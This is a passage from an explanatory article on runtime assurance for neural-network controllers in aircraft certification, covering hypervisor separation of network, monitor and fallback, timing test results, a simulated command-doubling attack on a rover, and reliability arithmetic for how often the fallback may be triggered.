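Nesti and colleagues ran the network, the monitor and the fallback on one chip, using a hypervisor, a small program that divides a computer into virtual machines, to separate the network from the other two. In the pendulum system, the network ran under Linux on three virtual processors, while the monitor and fallback ran under a real-time operating system on a fourth. The Linux side had no direct access to the motor or its sensors. The monitor also checked that the network's commands were recent, since a correct command can be as harmful as a wrong one if it arrives late.

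Over 10,000 samples, the round trip to the network and back took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds, always just under the 4-millisecond control period at worst. Even if the samples were independent, 10,000 without a miss could only support a claim that the miss rate is below about three per 10,000 cycles. At 250 cycles a second, that limit would still allow a late command every 13 seconds on average.

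In a test on the rover, the researchers simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The protected side reduced the speed near walls, and the rover finished its course. The limits worked against this one kind of bad output, but the test didn't include an attacker trying to break through the hypervisor.

A shared chip is a weakness for aircraft, because one hardware fault could disable the network, monitor and fallback together. Where losing all three would be catastrophic, the FAA's rule on single failures would call for a separate computer. The hypervisor also needs the high assurance level.

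### How much assurance the network still needs

Collins Aerospace claims that with runtime assurance, the learned component may still behave unexpectedly, but the architecture ensures that this never affects system safety. If so, assessors have little reason to examine the network's data or training. ASTM also hopes that manufacturers will be able to update the network after the first approval with few changes to the certification.

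The weakness in this argument is that monitors and fallbacks sometimes fail, and the network determines how often they are needed. The accident rate is roughly the number of times they are needed per hour multiplied by the chance that they fail each time, as with a chemical plant's control system and its emergency shutdown.

Suppose the target accident rate is 10⁻⁹ per hour and the monitor and fallback together fail on one demand in 100,000. To meet the target, the network can trigger them at most once every 10,000 hours. If a retrained version triggers them once every 100 hours, the accident rate is 100 times the target, even though the monitor and fallback have not changed.

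The network also affects the conditions in which the fallback is needed. Suppose the fallback fails on one demand in 100 in severe icing, and a tenth of all demands on it occur there because the network's training data contained little icing. The fallback then fails on at least one demand in 1,000 overall, however well it works in clear air. Evidence about the fallback therefore has to come from the conditions in which this particular network needs it.

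ASTM advises designers not to use runtime assurance as a substitute for a well-designed network. In the military study, the network's functions count as safety-critical despite the filter. Nagarajan and colleagues cite earlier work showing that an applicant can take partial credit for whatever assurance the network already has.

Even so, runtime assurance makes the requirement on the network far more realistic. Testing can't show that a network causes a catastrophe less than once in a billion hours. But it can show that the network triggers the fallback less than once in 10,000 hours. That takes about 30,000 hours of testing in which the fallback is never triggered, which 100 test rigs could complete in under two weeks. The manufacturer would have to repeat that test for each new version of the network, but could keep the proofs about the monitor and fallback as long as the aircraft and its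 operating conditions stayed the same.
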